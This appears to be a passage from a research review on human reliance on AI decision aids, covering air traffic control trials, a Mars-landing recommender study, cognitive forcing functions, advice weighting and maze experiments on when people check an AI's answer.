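| Italy, first | 6.6 | Accepted optimised advice as given, nudged the rest | Optimised highest |
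| Italy, second | 7.7 | No significant difference | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 | Accepted personal advice as given, often nudged the rest | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, second | 10.5 | Accepted personal and group advice, often changed the optimised | Personal and group above optimised |

Personalisation clearly affected how controllers responded, but it did not always make them favour the advice. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own approach than the personal advice, and the difference was significant with the plainest display. The personal models apparently matched controllers' own approaches poorly. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction and distance during the first stage, so there was often no single pattern to copy.

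Ratings of understanding differed significantly between the nine combinations only in Sweden, and pairwise comparisons found no significant difference between any two combinations. The spread of the ratings suggests that Swedish controllers had more trouble understanding the group advice in one conflict and the optimised advice in the other. In each conflict, they also agreed least with that kind of advice. Controllers who say that a proposal is hard to understand may partly mean that they would not have proposed it themselves.

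The display had no significant main effect. If anything, controllers responded less favourably as it showed more.

### The distance a controller likes to keep

Westin and his co-authors examined whether the separation each controller preferred could explain the responses. They split the controllers in each country in half by how close their usual margin was to the target margin in the optimised advice. Those with a similar margin generally responded better to the advice. When the display explained more, they continued to respond better or improved further, while those with a different margin generally became less favourable.

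The pattern is clearest in the second Italian conflict. With the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer half did not change the planned separation, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Once the text stated the target distance, controllers could compare it with the one they would have chosen.

This analysis needs some caution because comparing two halves on seven measures, with three displays and four conflicts, allows 84 tests. About four would be significant by chance, while eleven were significant, one of them in the opposite direction. The general pattern is therefore more convincing than any single result, especially with only seven or nine controllers in each half.

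Westin and his co-authors conclude that personalised advice is more acceptable, but their results support only the narrower claim that controllers accept advice with a margin close to the one they prefer, whichever model produced it. This makes the designer's job easier, because a margin is a single number that a controller could set, whereas a controller's whole style is hard to learn from a few dozen conflicts.

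The result also explains how transparency can work properly and still lower acceptance. Students who chose between two unmanned vehicles accepted more correct recommendations when they saw the aid's calculation. But the controllers in MAHALO had several safe solutions to choose from, and an explanation could reveal a mismatch with their own preferences that a heading alone didn't show. They used the information to tell proposals apart, as a check requires, but judged them by preference rather than safety.

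### Agreement without a second opinion

A controller will easily accept an aid that mirrors his or her own solutions, but the aid will also tend to be wrong when the controller is, so comparing their solutions will catch fewer errors. Suppose a controller usually resolves crossing traffic by turning one aircraft right, and on one occasion overlooks a third aircraft in its new path. An aid that has learned this habit may propose the same turn. The match looks like a second opinion, so the controller has less reason to search the screen again.

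In their follow-up to MUFASA, Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge that conformance, the match between an aid's advice and a controller's own solution, does not measure the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors. According to Westin's thesis, personalised systems can also increase trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable they are. The researchers nevertheless suggest introducing an aid with highly conformal advice and reducing the match as controllers come to trust it, so that the aid could teach them better solutions. Under this plan, controllers would form their trust while the aid repeated their own solutions. They would later need that trust when it gave different advice, with no experience of how reliable that advice was.

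A better compromise is to separate preference from calculation. Controllers are often entitled to their own preferences about how much margin to keep and whether to pass behind or in front, but whether a given turn will keep that margin from every aircraft in the area is a matter of fact. An aid could adopt the controller's margin and still calculate independently which turns achieve it. Disagreements would then be rarer and more informative, because fewer of them would be about taste. Westin and his co-authors suggest a similar system for future research, which would optimise its solutions but let controllers tune parameters such as the separation distance.

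The solution space diagram can also provide some of the missing independence. In the example of the overlooked aircraft, the diagram would show the proposed turn in a coloured zone if the third aircraft was at the same altitude, even though the controller and the aid agreed on the turn. But this helps only if the controller looks at the ring, and a controller who agrees with the aid has one less reason to look.

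Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into guidelines. They advise that an aid should mainly seek the best solution rather than imitate the controller. It should adjust that solution to the controller's preferences where sensible and explain any departure from them. They also write that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing, but the controller cannot know that in advance. Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO tested deliberately unsafe advice, so the experiments cannot show that controllers would manage without transparency.

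Another guideline is that an aid should give its advice before the operator has decided what to do. This should make controllers more likely to accept the advice, since people dislike revising a decision, and it spares a busy controller from solving the problem twice. But the controller then no longer makes an independent assessment first. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's summary for the European Union, notes that advice becomes an implicit reference for the controller's own judgement and can steer controllers towards one type of solution. For example, all the advice in MAHALO turned a single aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. The summary also notes that an aid can add to the workload, because a controller who still works out a solution must then compare it with the machine's.

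### When controllers want an explanation

In the Spanish trials of the TAPAS project, how much explanation people wanted depended on how much time they had. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two prototypes, one for planning traffic a day ahead and one for resolving conflicts in real time.

The planning prototype identified sectors where demand would exceed capacity by more than 10 per cent, and relieved them by delaying flights on the ground or limiting their altitude. A neural network chose the delays, and a decision tree trained to imitate the network supplied the reasons for each flight. Because the reasons come from the tree, they are reliable only to the extent that the tree matches the network.

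The planners found the explanations appropriate but too detailed for daily work. They expected to need the step-by-step account in training and certification. Otherwise, they wanted to know what a solution would do to each sector, including the total delay and the number of flights affected. They already rely on an automatic system that allocates delays without showing how it does so, and they trust it because it works.

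Controllers handling live conflicts wanted even less information. Their prototype listed each conflict and ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve it, but the controllers asked for one solution by default, with the option of looking for others. The facts they used most were which aircraft were involved, how soon they would meet, how close they would come, and when the diverted aircraft should return to its route. They cared more about seeing a solution's effect before deciding than about reading why the computer had chosen it. They also disliked looking away from the radar screen, so the developers moved the aid's display onto it.

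Most controllers said that further explanation would not have helped them understand more, because they could interpret a conflict from experience. Yet they tended to accept instructions they disagreed with, provided that these solved the conflict. This is reasonable when several solutions are safe and time is short. But in practice they were checking only whether the conflict would disappear, and a solution that removes one conflict can create a new problem a few minutes later.

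In some runs, the researchers made the prototype malfunction while it was giving instructions by itself. The controllers noticed every time and took over successfully. Valle and colleagues had expected this of well-trained people, but the controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills they had used. The paper does not state how many people took part, and its findings come from questionnaires, observation and debriefings over three days for each prototype, so they are better evidence of what controllers want than of what helps them.

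The ARTIMATION project compared explanations more directly. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues presented solutions in three forms to 21 controllers, some experienced and some students. The plain form showed the proposed routes and instructions. A heat map added the safe and unsafe routes the computer had explored. A storyboard set out the steps over time, with an alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

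Participants rated the plain form easiest to understand. In easy conflicts, it scored 4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the heat map and 3.56 for the storyboard. In hard conflicts, it scored 3.89 and the others scored 3.11 each. The explanations did not help people understand why the computer had generated a solution. On that question, all three forms scored 3.44 in hard conflicts and between 4.22 and 4.33 in easy ones. These averages are consistent with nine respondents rather than 21, so they probably describe only part of the group. They are also self-ratings rather than tests of understanding.

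### Automatic decisions and common constraints

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) presented the lessons of MAHALO and ARTIMATION to experts at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The agency had begun to distinguish explanations for developers from explanations for front-line operators. The Spanish trials support that distinction, since planners wanted explanations of the algorithm's steps for certification and of its consequences for their daily work.

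In March 2024, EASA published a second issue of its guidance on machine learning. Level 1 covers applications that enhance human capabilities. Level 2 introduces "human-AI teaming" and, as AINonline (2024) reported, prepares the way for systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. If the controller does nothing, an aid that needs consent leaves the traffic as it is, while a system that acts under oversight carries out its own solution.

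MUFASA included one condition in which the advice expired after 15 seconds unless the controller accepted it, and another in which the computer implemented it after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. Westin found no difference between them. But controllers usually answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out, so the computer rarely implemented advice without an answer. A harder test would involve controllers who are busy elsewhere for longer than 15 seconds.

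Another way to share the work is to give some flights entirely to the computer. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) describes simulations of this with controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic. In an early experiment, controllers decided which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the system's suggestions. In a later one, they preferred a scheme that accounted for how flights would interact over one based simply on traffic flows.

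Dividing the flights does not remove the need for shared awareness, because an aircraft under human control can still come into conflict with one under the computer's. De Rooij concludes that the automation must be able to issue the same instructions as controllers and work with the same constraints from letters of agreement, which set out how control centres hand flights over to one another. A computer without these constraints could choose a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft apart but delivers one of them to the next centre at the wrong altitude. The controller would see the manoeuvre on the radar without knowing that the computer had not accounted for the agreement.

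Researchers have also begun to test whether AI agents can do the controller's job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes assessing them on a regulator-certified simulator curriculum for trainee controllers, with expert instructors taking part in the evaluation. Such a test could show where an agent makes mistakes before anyone asks controllers to catch them. MUFASA used only solutions that were known to work, so it did not have to deal with mistaken advice.

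## A Mars landing experiment that showed conditions before the recommendation

Air traffic controllers who receive advice before they have worked on a conflict have no solution of their own to compare it with. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) looked for a way to involve operators earlier, because an operator has to work backwards from the suggestion when an aid gathers the information, interprets it and suggests a decision. They proposed first showing operators the conditions that the aid had taken into account, and then its recommendation. This would work with any algorithm, including one too complex to explain.

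### Landing a probe

Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. An "AI Mission Computer" advised them, with answers that the researchers had scripted in advance. A full round went as follows:

1. The participant viewed three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the weather around the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.
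2. The participant judged whether these conditions were safe or risky, and then learned the computer's verdict on the same question.
3. Six charts described the computer's proposed trajectory, including the probe's speed and heating, with shading to mark safe, risky and dangerous values.
4. The participant chose to execute or abort the landing, and the computer then revealed its own choice.
5. The participant made the final decision.

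Two of the six groups skipped the first two steps and saw only the charts. Another two viewed the conditions, and the remaining two viewed them and answered a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half of the groups also had to rate each chart as "good", "bad" or "maybe".

Srivastava and her colleagues recruited 90 people online for each of two phases, or about 15 per group. After six practice rounds, those who met a set standard completed ten more. In phase one, the computer's recommendation was always right. In phase two, it was right in 60 per cent of cases and failed under a particular weather condition. The researchers did not disclose this condition because they wanted to see whether participants would notice the computer's mistakes and work out when they occurred.

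### Fewer wrong recommendations accepted

The table shows how often participants agreed with the computer, and the effect of seeing the conditions. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them.

| | Phase one: computer always right | Phase two: computer right in 60 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer agreement, charts only | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| First-answer agreement, conditions shown | 80–95% | 55–70% |
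| Effect on first-answer agreement | F = 10.425, p = 0.0001 | F = 1.577, p = 0.2127 |
| Effect on final agreement | F = 0.076, p = 0.9265 | F = 2.597, p = 0.0806 |
| Effect on final agreement with wrong advice | No wrong advice | F = 8.115, p = 0.0006 |

In phase one, participants who had seen the conditions gave better first answers. After participants learned the computer's choice, final agreement averaged about 90 per cent whether or not they had seen the conditions. Those who had only the charts reached the same level by changing their answers.

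In phase two, seeing the conditions did not significantly affect first-answer agreement or overall final agreement, but it significantly reduced final agreement when the computer was wrong. As participants engaged more with the conditions, their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40 per cent and their agreement with right advice rose towards 100 per cent.

Over ten rounds, a participant who accepted all six right recommendations and 40 per cent of the four wrong ones would make 8.4 correct decisions, compared with the computer's six. This would not necessarily be complementary performance, because similar people might have done just as well in phase two without any recommendation. In phase one, the first answers of participants who saw the conditions were right 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

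Having to rate the charts had no significant effect on agreement in either phase. This suggests that participants gained more from information about the landing conditions than from a closer look at the proposed solution.

In phase one, participants who saw the conditions reported more effort but less frustration on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and thought they had performed better. In phase two, they reported more effort (F = 3.57) and mental demand (F = 6.54), but their frustration and their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. Seeing the conditions had no significant effect on trust in the computer.

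### When agreement means shared error

Srivastava and colleagues used first-answer agreement as what they call a crude measure of shared situation awareness. But agreement guarantees a correct understanding only if the computer is always right. The computer was always right in phase one, but in phase two a participant could agree with it on a wrong answer.

A short calculation shows how little the measure can reveal in phase two. Let h be the share of cases in which the participant's first answer is right, and assume that the participant's errors are independent of the computer's. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

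agreement = 0.6h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.2h.

A participant who is right 70 per cent of the time would agree with the computer in 54 per cent of cases, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time would agree in 58 per cent. With only ten decisions per person, a difference this small is easy to miss, so the non-significant result for first answers in phase two is weak evidence that the conditions did not help. Counting correct first answers would have been a much more sensitive test.

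The researchers describe 60 per cent as the ideal level of agreement in phase two, because a perfect participant would agree only when the computer was right. But participants can also reach 60 per cent while making fewer correct decisions. A participant who agrees with all six right recommendations and none of the four wrong ones makes ten correct decisions. One who agrees with four right and two wrong recommendations makes six, and one who agrees with two right and all four wrong makes only two.

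Agreement above 60 per cent is more informative, since independent errors cannot produce it on average. Participants who saw only the charts gave the same first answer as the computer in 60 to 75 per cent of cases. They had not yet seen its recommendation, so they were not deferring to it. More likely, the charts misled them in some of the cases where the computer was wrong. If agreement were used to measure shared awareness, these participants would seem better informed than those who had seen the weather, because they agreed with the computer more often.

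### Comparing the conclusions with the results

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that contextual information improves team performance regardless of how accurate the aid is, but their phase one results do not support this. In that phase, final agreement was the same as final accuracy, and seeing the conditions made no detectable difference to it. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, their earlier paper on phase one alone, reports that final team performance did not improve significantly. The phase two results support the conclusion better, because participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with no sign that they rejected more right ones. However, the researchers report no test of final accuracy for that phase.

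The evidence about over-reliance comes entirely from phase two, because phase one contained no wrong advice for participants to accept. The paper also cites phase one as evidence that seeing the conditions protected people from over-reliance, because participants with only the charts changed their answers to match the computer's more often (F = 18.95, p < 0.0001). But these participants had made more mistakes to begin with and were right to change their answers. Seeing the conditions made participants more confident in their own performance only in phase one, although the paper claims it did so in both phases.

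The experiment compares having information about the conditions with not having it. The paper emphasizes showing the conditions before the recommendation, but the experiment cannot show whether this order mattered because no group saw the conditions after the recommendation. It also cannot show whether recording a first answer helped, because all six groups gave one before learning the computer's choice.

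Participants who saw the conditions also received the computer's verdict on whether those conditions were safe or risky. This verdict was correct in both phases, even when the computer's later recommendation was wrong. A participant could therefore have become suspicious because the computer called the conditions risky and then recommended a landing. The benefit may have come from the raw data, the verdict or both. Testing a group that saw the three screens without the verdict would have separated these explanations.

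The researchers did not measure situation awareness directly in all the groups, and they acknowledge that they could not verify an increase. They infer one from better decisions, reasoning that high-performing teams have shared mental models. But a correct verdict from the computer could improve decisions without improving participants' understanding of the weather.

The setting was also easier than most real operations. The participants were lay people with no time limit, and the researchers designed the computer's errors so that novices could detect them. An operator with a minute to decide, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, would not have time to study three screens and six charts carefully. Experts might recognise a dangerous condition faster, but they might also rely more habitually on an aid that has worked well for them.

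### Asking for an answer before giving advice

Recording a person's first answer, before they see the aid's advice, makes reliance much easier to measure, although the Mars experiment did not test the value of a first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when either the person or the aid is right and the other is wrong. If the person was right at first, they can keep their answer or switch to the wrong advice, which is over-reliance. If the person was wrong, they can switch to the right advice or keep their wrong answer. When the first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid.

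*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures based on the same idea. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the aid's. The "weight of advice" applies to numerical estimates and is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 25 per cent. To judge whether the change was wise, researchers also need to know whether the person or the aid was right, since *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

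Asking for a first answer may also change the decision itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people stop and think at the moment of decision. Their 199 participants, recruited online, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated aid identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the questions and explained its proposed replacements.

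Some participants saw the aid's proposal and explanation at once. Others had a forcing function, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the proposal. On questions where the aid was wrong, participants who saw its proposal at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a forcing function. The forcing functions raised correct answers to these questions from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no aid got 49 per cent of them right, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

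Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient, however, was almost the same, at 56 per cent without forcing and 57 per cent with it. Since the aid was wrong in a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy when the aid was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. This estimate is rough because the published averages come from a statistical model, but it suggests that forcing reduced the benefit of good advice while helping participants resist bad advice.

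Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing functions, so answering first did not clearly work better than a 30-second delay. The delay may also have given participants time to form an answer. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so operators might well switch such a feature off if they could.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of over-reliance to the incentives in aided decisions. In an experiment with 180 participants, paying extra for independent decisions reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of person and AI. This suggests that some people who follow wrong advice could do better on their own but have too little reason to make the effort.

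The order in which people see information also matters, according to *First Impressions* (2026). In that study, AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came first, and much less when people had already formed an opinion from the reviews. Reading reviews is very different from planning a flight with a finished route already on the screen, as some of Layton's pilots did, but this result is more direct evidence about order than the Mars experiment provides.

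### Holding on to the first answer

The main objection to asking for a first answer is that people may become attached to it and reject better advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew what each food was, gave an estimate and then saw five estimates by other people. A second, "blindfolded" group saw a letter instead of the food's name and had to rely on six estimates by others.

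Advice reduced the first group's average error from 91.2 to 76.2 calories. The blindfolded students knew less but had a lower average error of 66.0 calories. Those who had given their own estimate kept it unchanged in 52.5 per cent of cases. A simple average of the six available estimates would have had an error of about 55 calories, so neither group made full use of the advice.

A second study suggests that the problem persists even when people are not asked for a first answer. Students who knew the food saw the advice straight away and gave only a final estimate. Their average error was 76.0 calories, almost the same as before, compared with 66.1 for the blindfolded group. People apparently form a private opinion whenever they know enough to do so, and then favour the advice closest to it.

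In a third study, the blindfolded students made an estimate from the advice, then learned the food's name and could revise their estimate. Their final average error was 66.2 calories, compared with 78.2 for students who had known the food from the start. This result favours giving advice first. But the advice came from several people who knew about as much as the students did, so averaging cancelled many of the individual errors. Advice from a single aid can't be averaged this way, and an operator who has seen nothing else has no way to tell when it is wrong.

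Other research confirms that people often give advice too little weight. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They found that people moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for each to give the other's estimate is 50 per cent.

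*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) compared people's use of advice with a calculated optimum. The 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots, stated their confidence, and then saw the answer and confidence of an artificial adviser. They gave more weight to better advisers, but still gave too much to their own judgements. They fell furthest short of the optimum with the better advisers, and telling them how accurate they and the adviser were did not solve the problem.

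Confidence seems to matter most when it concerns a particular answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases from 27 participants whose first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who switched half of the time at a confidence of 3 would therefore switch 37 per cent of the time at 4 and 25 per cent at 5. The analysis accounted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence was associated with resistance even to good advice. But the analysis was exploratory and the sample was small.

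Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found no such link between students' general confidence in their unaided work and how much they used an aid. Eighty students sorted simulated products into good and faulty ones, first alone and then with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Their ability to tell the products apart, measured as d′, averaged 1.79 when they worked alone. With the better aid, which scored 2.6, they reached only 2.0, or 2.5 if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. With the worse aid, which scored 1.05, they fell to 1.6. They used good advice too little and bad advice too much, although nobody asked them for an answer before the aid gave its advice. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw the task as teamwork and felt that both partners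 should contribute.

People who give their own answer before seeing advice can still be swayed by it if it is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical professionals in pathology made estimates on their own and then again with an AI prediction. They gave the prediction almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and their answers moved towards it whether or not the system was accurate. Those who were more confident at first tended to defer less.

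Researchers disagree about why people discount advice. One explanation listed in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from their starting point. Another is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel prefer the second, partly because students discounted advice even when they had not recorded a first estimate. If they are right, an aid that shows its reasons could let operators answer first with less risk of dismissing good advice. But participants in Buçinca's experiment saw explanations and still seem to have lost some of the benefit of good advice.

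How much a first answer helps also depends on whether the operator or the computer is usually right. In phase one of the Mars experiment, participants could only lose by keeping an answer that differed from the computer's. In phase two, the computer was right so seldom that an informed participant often had good reason to disagree with it. Neither phase tested an aid that is better than the operator but still makes mistakes the operator could catch. Breast-screening programmes must consider this case when deciding whether radiologists should read a mammogram before or after seeing the AI's result.

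## Maze experiments on when people check an AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think even if they see no point in it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked when people check an aid's answer without being made to. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, often without realizing it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem.

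### What checking costs and what it gains

Suppose someone earns 50 cents for each maze they get right, and an aid suggests the right exit four times out of five. Accepting every suggestion takes no effort and earns 40 cents per maze on average. Someone who checks and always finds the right exit earns 50 cents, which is 10 cents more. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it feels like less than 10 cents' worth of work.

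Solving a hard maze alone might feel like 12 cents' worth of effort, in which case the person does better to accept the aid's suggestion without checking it. If the aid draws its proposed path on the maze, tracing the line might take only 3 cents' worth of effort. In one maze out of five, the line crosses a wall and the person still has to solve the maze. Checking then takes an average of 5.4 cents' worth of effort, and the person does better to check.

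| Maze and explanation | Effort of solving alone (cents) | Effort of using the explanation (cents) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, none | 12 | – | Accept the suggestion |
| Hard, marked path | 12 | 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.4 | Trace the path |
| Hard, written directions | 12 | 11 + 0.2 × 12 = 13.4 | Accept the suggestion |
| Easy, marked path | 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 | Solve the maze |

The explanation changes the best choice only in the second row. People would solve an easy maze anyway, and written directions save little time if following them takes almost as long as solving the maze.

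People have less reason to check a more reliable aid. If the aid is right 98 times out of 100, accepting every suggestion earns 49 cents and checking can add only one cent, too little to justify the effort of tracing the line. This would explain why transparency helped Gegoff's participants reject wrong recommendations only when the aid was less reliable.

The figures above are invented and assume that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. When Vasconcelos and colleagues tried out their mazes, people working alone were right 83.5 per cent of the time. The researchers made their aid about as accurate, at 80 per cent, so people gained very little accuracy by solving a maze themselves instead of accepting the suggestion.

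### Five experiments with 731 people

Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated aid suggested an exit, and participants could accept the suggestion or choose another. They practised first alone and then with the aid, learning after each maze whether they had been right. In the main part they got no feedback, and the researchers never stated how accurate the aid was.

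Some participants saw only the aid's suggestion, while others also saw its proposed path, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could catch every error by checking either form of explanation against the maze.

Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone guessing at random would have accepted 25 per cent. A positive difference in the table means over-reliance was higher in the first of the two conditions.

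| Conditions compared | Maze | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only and marked path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only and marked path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only and marked path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions and marked path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions and marked path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
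| Bonus of 1 cent and bonus of 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Suggestion only and marked path, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These differences come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. They are probably log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the marked path as with it.

The first experiment, with 340 people, compared showing only the suggestion with showing the marked path. As the researchers had predicted, the marked path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes and made no clear difference in easy ones. They had also expected a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one, though the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect. Among people who saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was much higher in medium mazes than in easy ones.

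In the second experiment, another 170 people received written directions. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the marked path, and did no better than people who had no explanation. The directions described the same route as the marked path, but the reader had to follow them square by square across the maze.

The third experiment was designed to make errors in hard mazes as obvious as possible. Sixteen people saw a line that stopped where it met a wall, and 15 saw a line that turned blue after crossing one. Those who saw the blue line accepted no wrong suggestions, but the group was very small. Even if 18 per cent of people would accept at least one wrong suggestion, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

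The blue line also required information about where the aid had gone wrong, and a real aid with that information would not have proposed the path. In some tasks, a separate program could supply this information, as the solution space diagram does for air traffic controllers. Without such a program, people have to find the error themselves.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. The larger bonus reduced over-reliance, but the marked path, which made the answer easier to check, seems to have reduced it more.

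The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants chose repeatedly between a maze that earned them 100 credits and came with only a suggestion, and a maze that earned them fewer credits but came with an explanation. After each choice, the computer adjusted the smaller reward until the two options seemed about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 credits more for a marked path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for a marked path than for written directions.

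The first three experiments could have produced the same results even if participants weren't weighing costs and benefits, because a wall under a coloured line is easier to notice than one described in a list of turns. The effect of the bonus is better evidence for the theory, because the bonus changed how often people accepted wrong suggestions while the mazes and explanations stayed equally easy to read. But money cannot be the only benefit, since participants in the first three experiments received a flat four dollars and could have earned it fastest by accepting every suggestion. Many still checked, perhaps because they wanted to be right or, as a few remarked, because they enjoyed the mazes.

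Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried to test similar ideas with questions about Wikipedia articles, where the explanation highlighted the answer in one paragraph or in five. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Afterwards they concluded that five paragraphs were too easy to skim for the highlights to save much work, and many participants reported skimming. This is plausible, but unless researchers measure the effort of a task beforehand, they can always reconcile a disappointing result with the theory by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard.

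### A marked path and a list of weighted factors

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Whether the explanation truthfully describes how the aid reached the answer matters much less for a single decision.

A person can verify the aid's answer to a maze by following the path it marked. This takes time in proportion to the path's length, however many dead ends the maze has. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, no matter how the aid found it. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find and quick to check. But if the path crosses a wall, the person learns only that this path fails, since another might lead to the same exit.

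An aid that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the weighted factors behind its prediction: two previous convictions (+3), aged 22 (+2), steady job (−1). A judge can confirm that the defendant is 22 and that the points add up to 4. The list does not show whether being 22 should add two points or one, and even perfect weights could not determine what this defendant will do, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet. The judge learns how the aid made its prediction but still has to decide whether to believe it.

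A list of factors can occasionally expose a gross mistake. If an aid diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare because wrong answers often come with credible reasons. The reason given for a correct answer can also be bad, and a person who notices this may reject the answer or else has to solve the problem from the beginning.

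The same form of explanation can help people check an answer in one task and be useless in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the aid's answer. If an aid calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the highlights are accurate, but the reviewer may call the film terrible later in the review.

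Checking is also harder when the question is which answer is best. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, all reachable, and ask which is nearest. They predict that marking a path to the proposed exit would help little, while showing the shortest paths to all three would let people compare them. The airline pilots in Layton's third case faced this kind of problem, because they could not tell from seeing the computer's eastern route on the map whether it was better than going west.

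Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the aid's recommendation in five, and in all five the person and the aid together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the person and the aid together did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the recommendation and the aid's confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The clean division is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known.

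Even a poor aid is useful if people can verify its answers. In an example from the same paper, an aid that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories is right only 10 per cent of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone can accept the aid's correct answers and sort the remaining pictures unaided, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. With a far better aid, checking may not be worth the time. If a person is right in 60 per cent of cases and the aid in 99.999 per cent, Fok and Weld consider it appropriate to follow the aid when in doubt, even in the rare case where it is wrong.

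Results on partial explanations fit the idea that checking is a matter of degree. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, including one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with the help of suggestions. Partial explanations, which withheld information to make people think, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but less than full explanations, which gave people everything they needed to check.

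*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse of the maze result. Explanations based on the features behind a prediction reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The two findings are compatible if "hard" means different things. A large maze takes longer to search, but anyone can still recognise a wall. When a decision is hard because people do not know which features matter, they cannot judge the explanation either.

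### Explanations that make people agree

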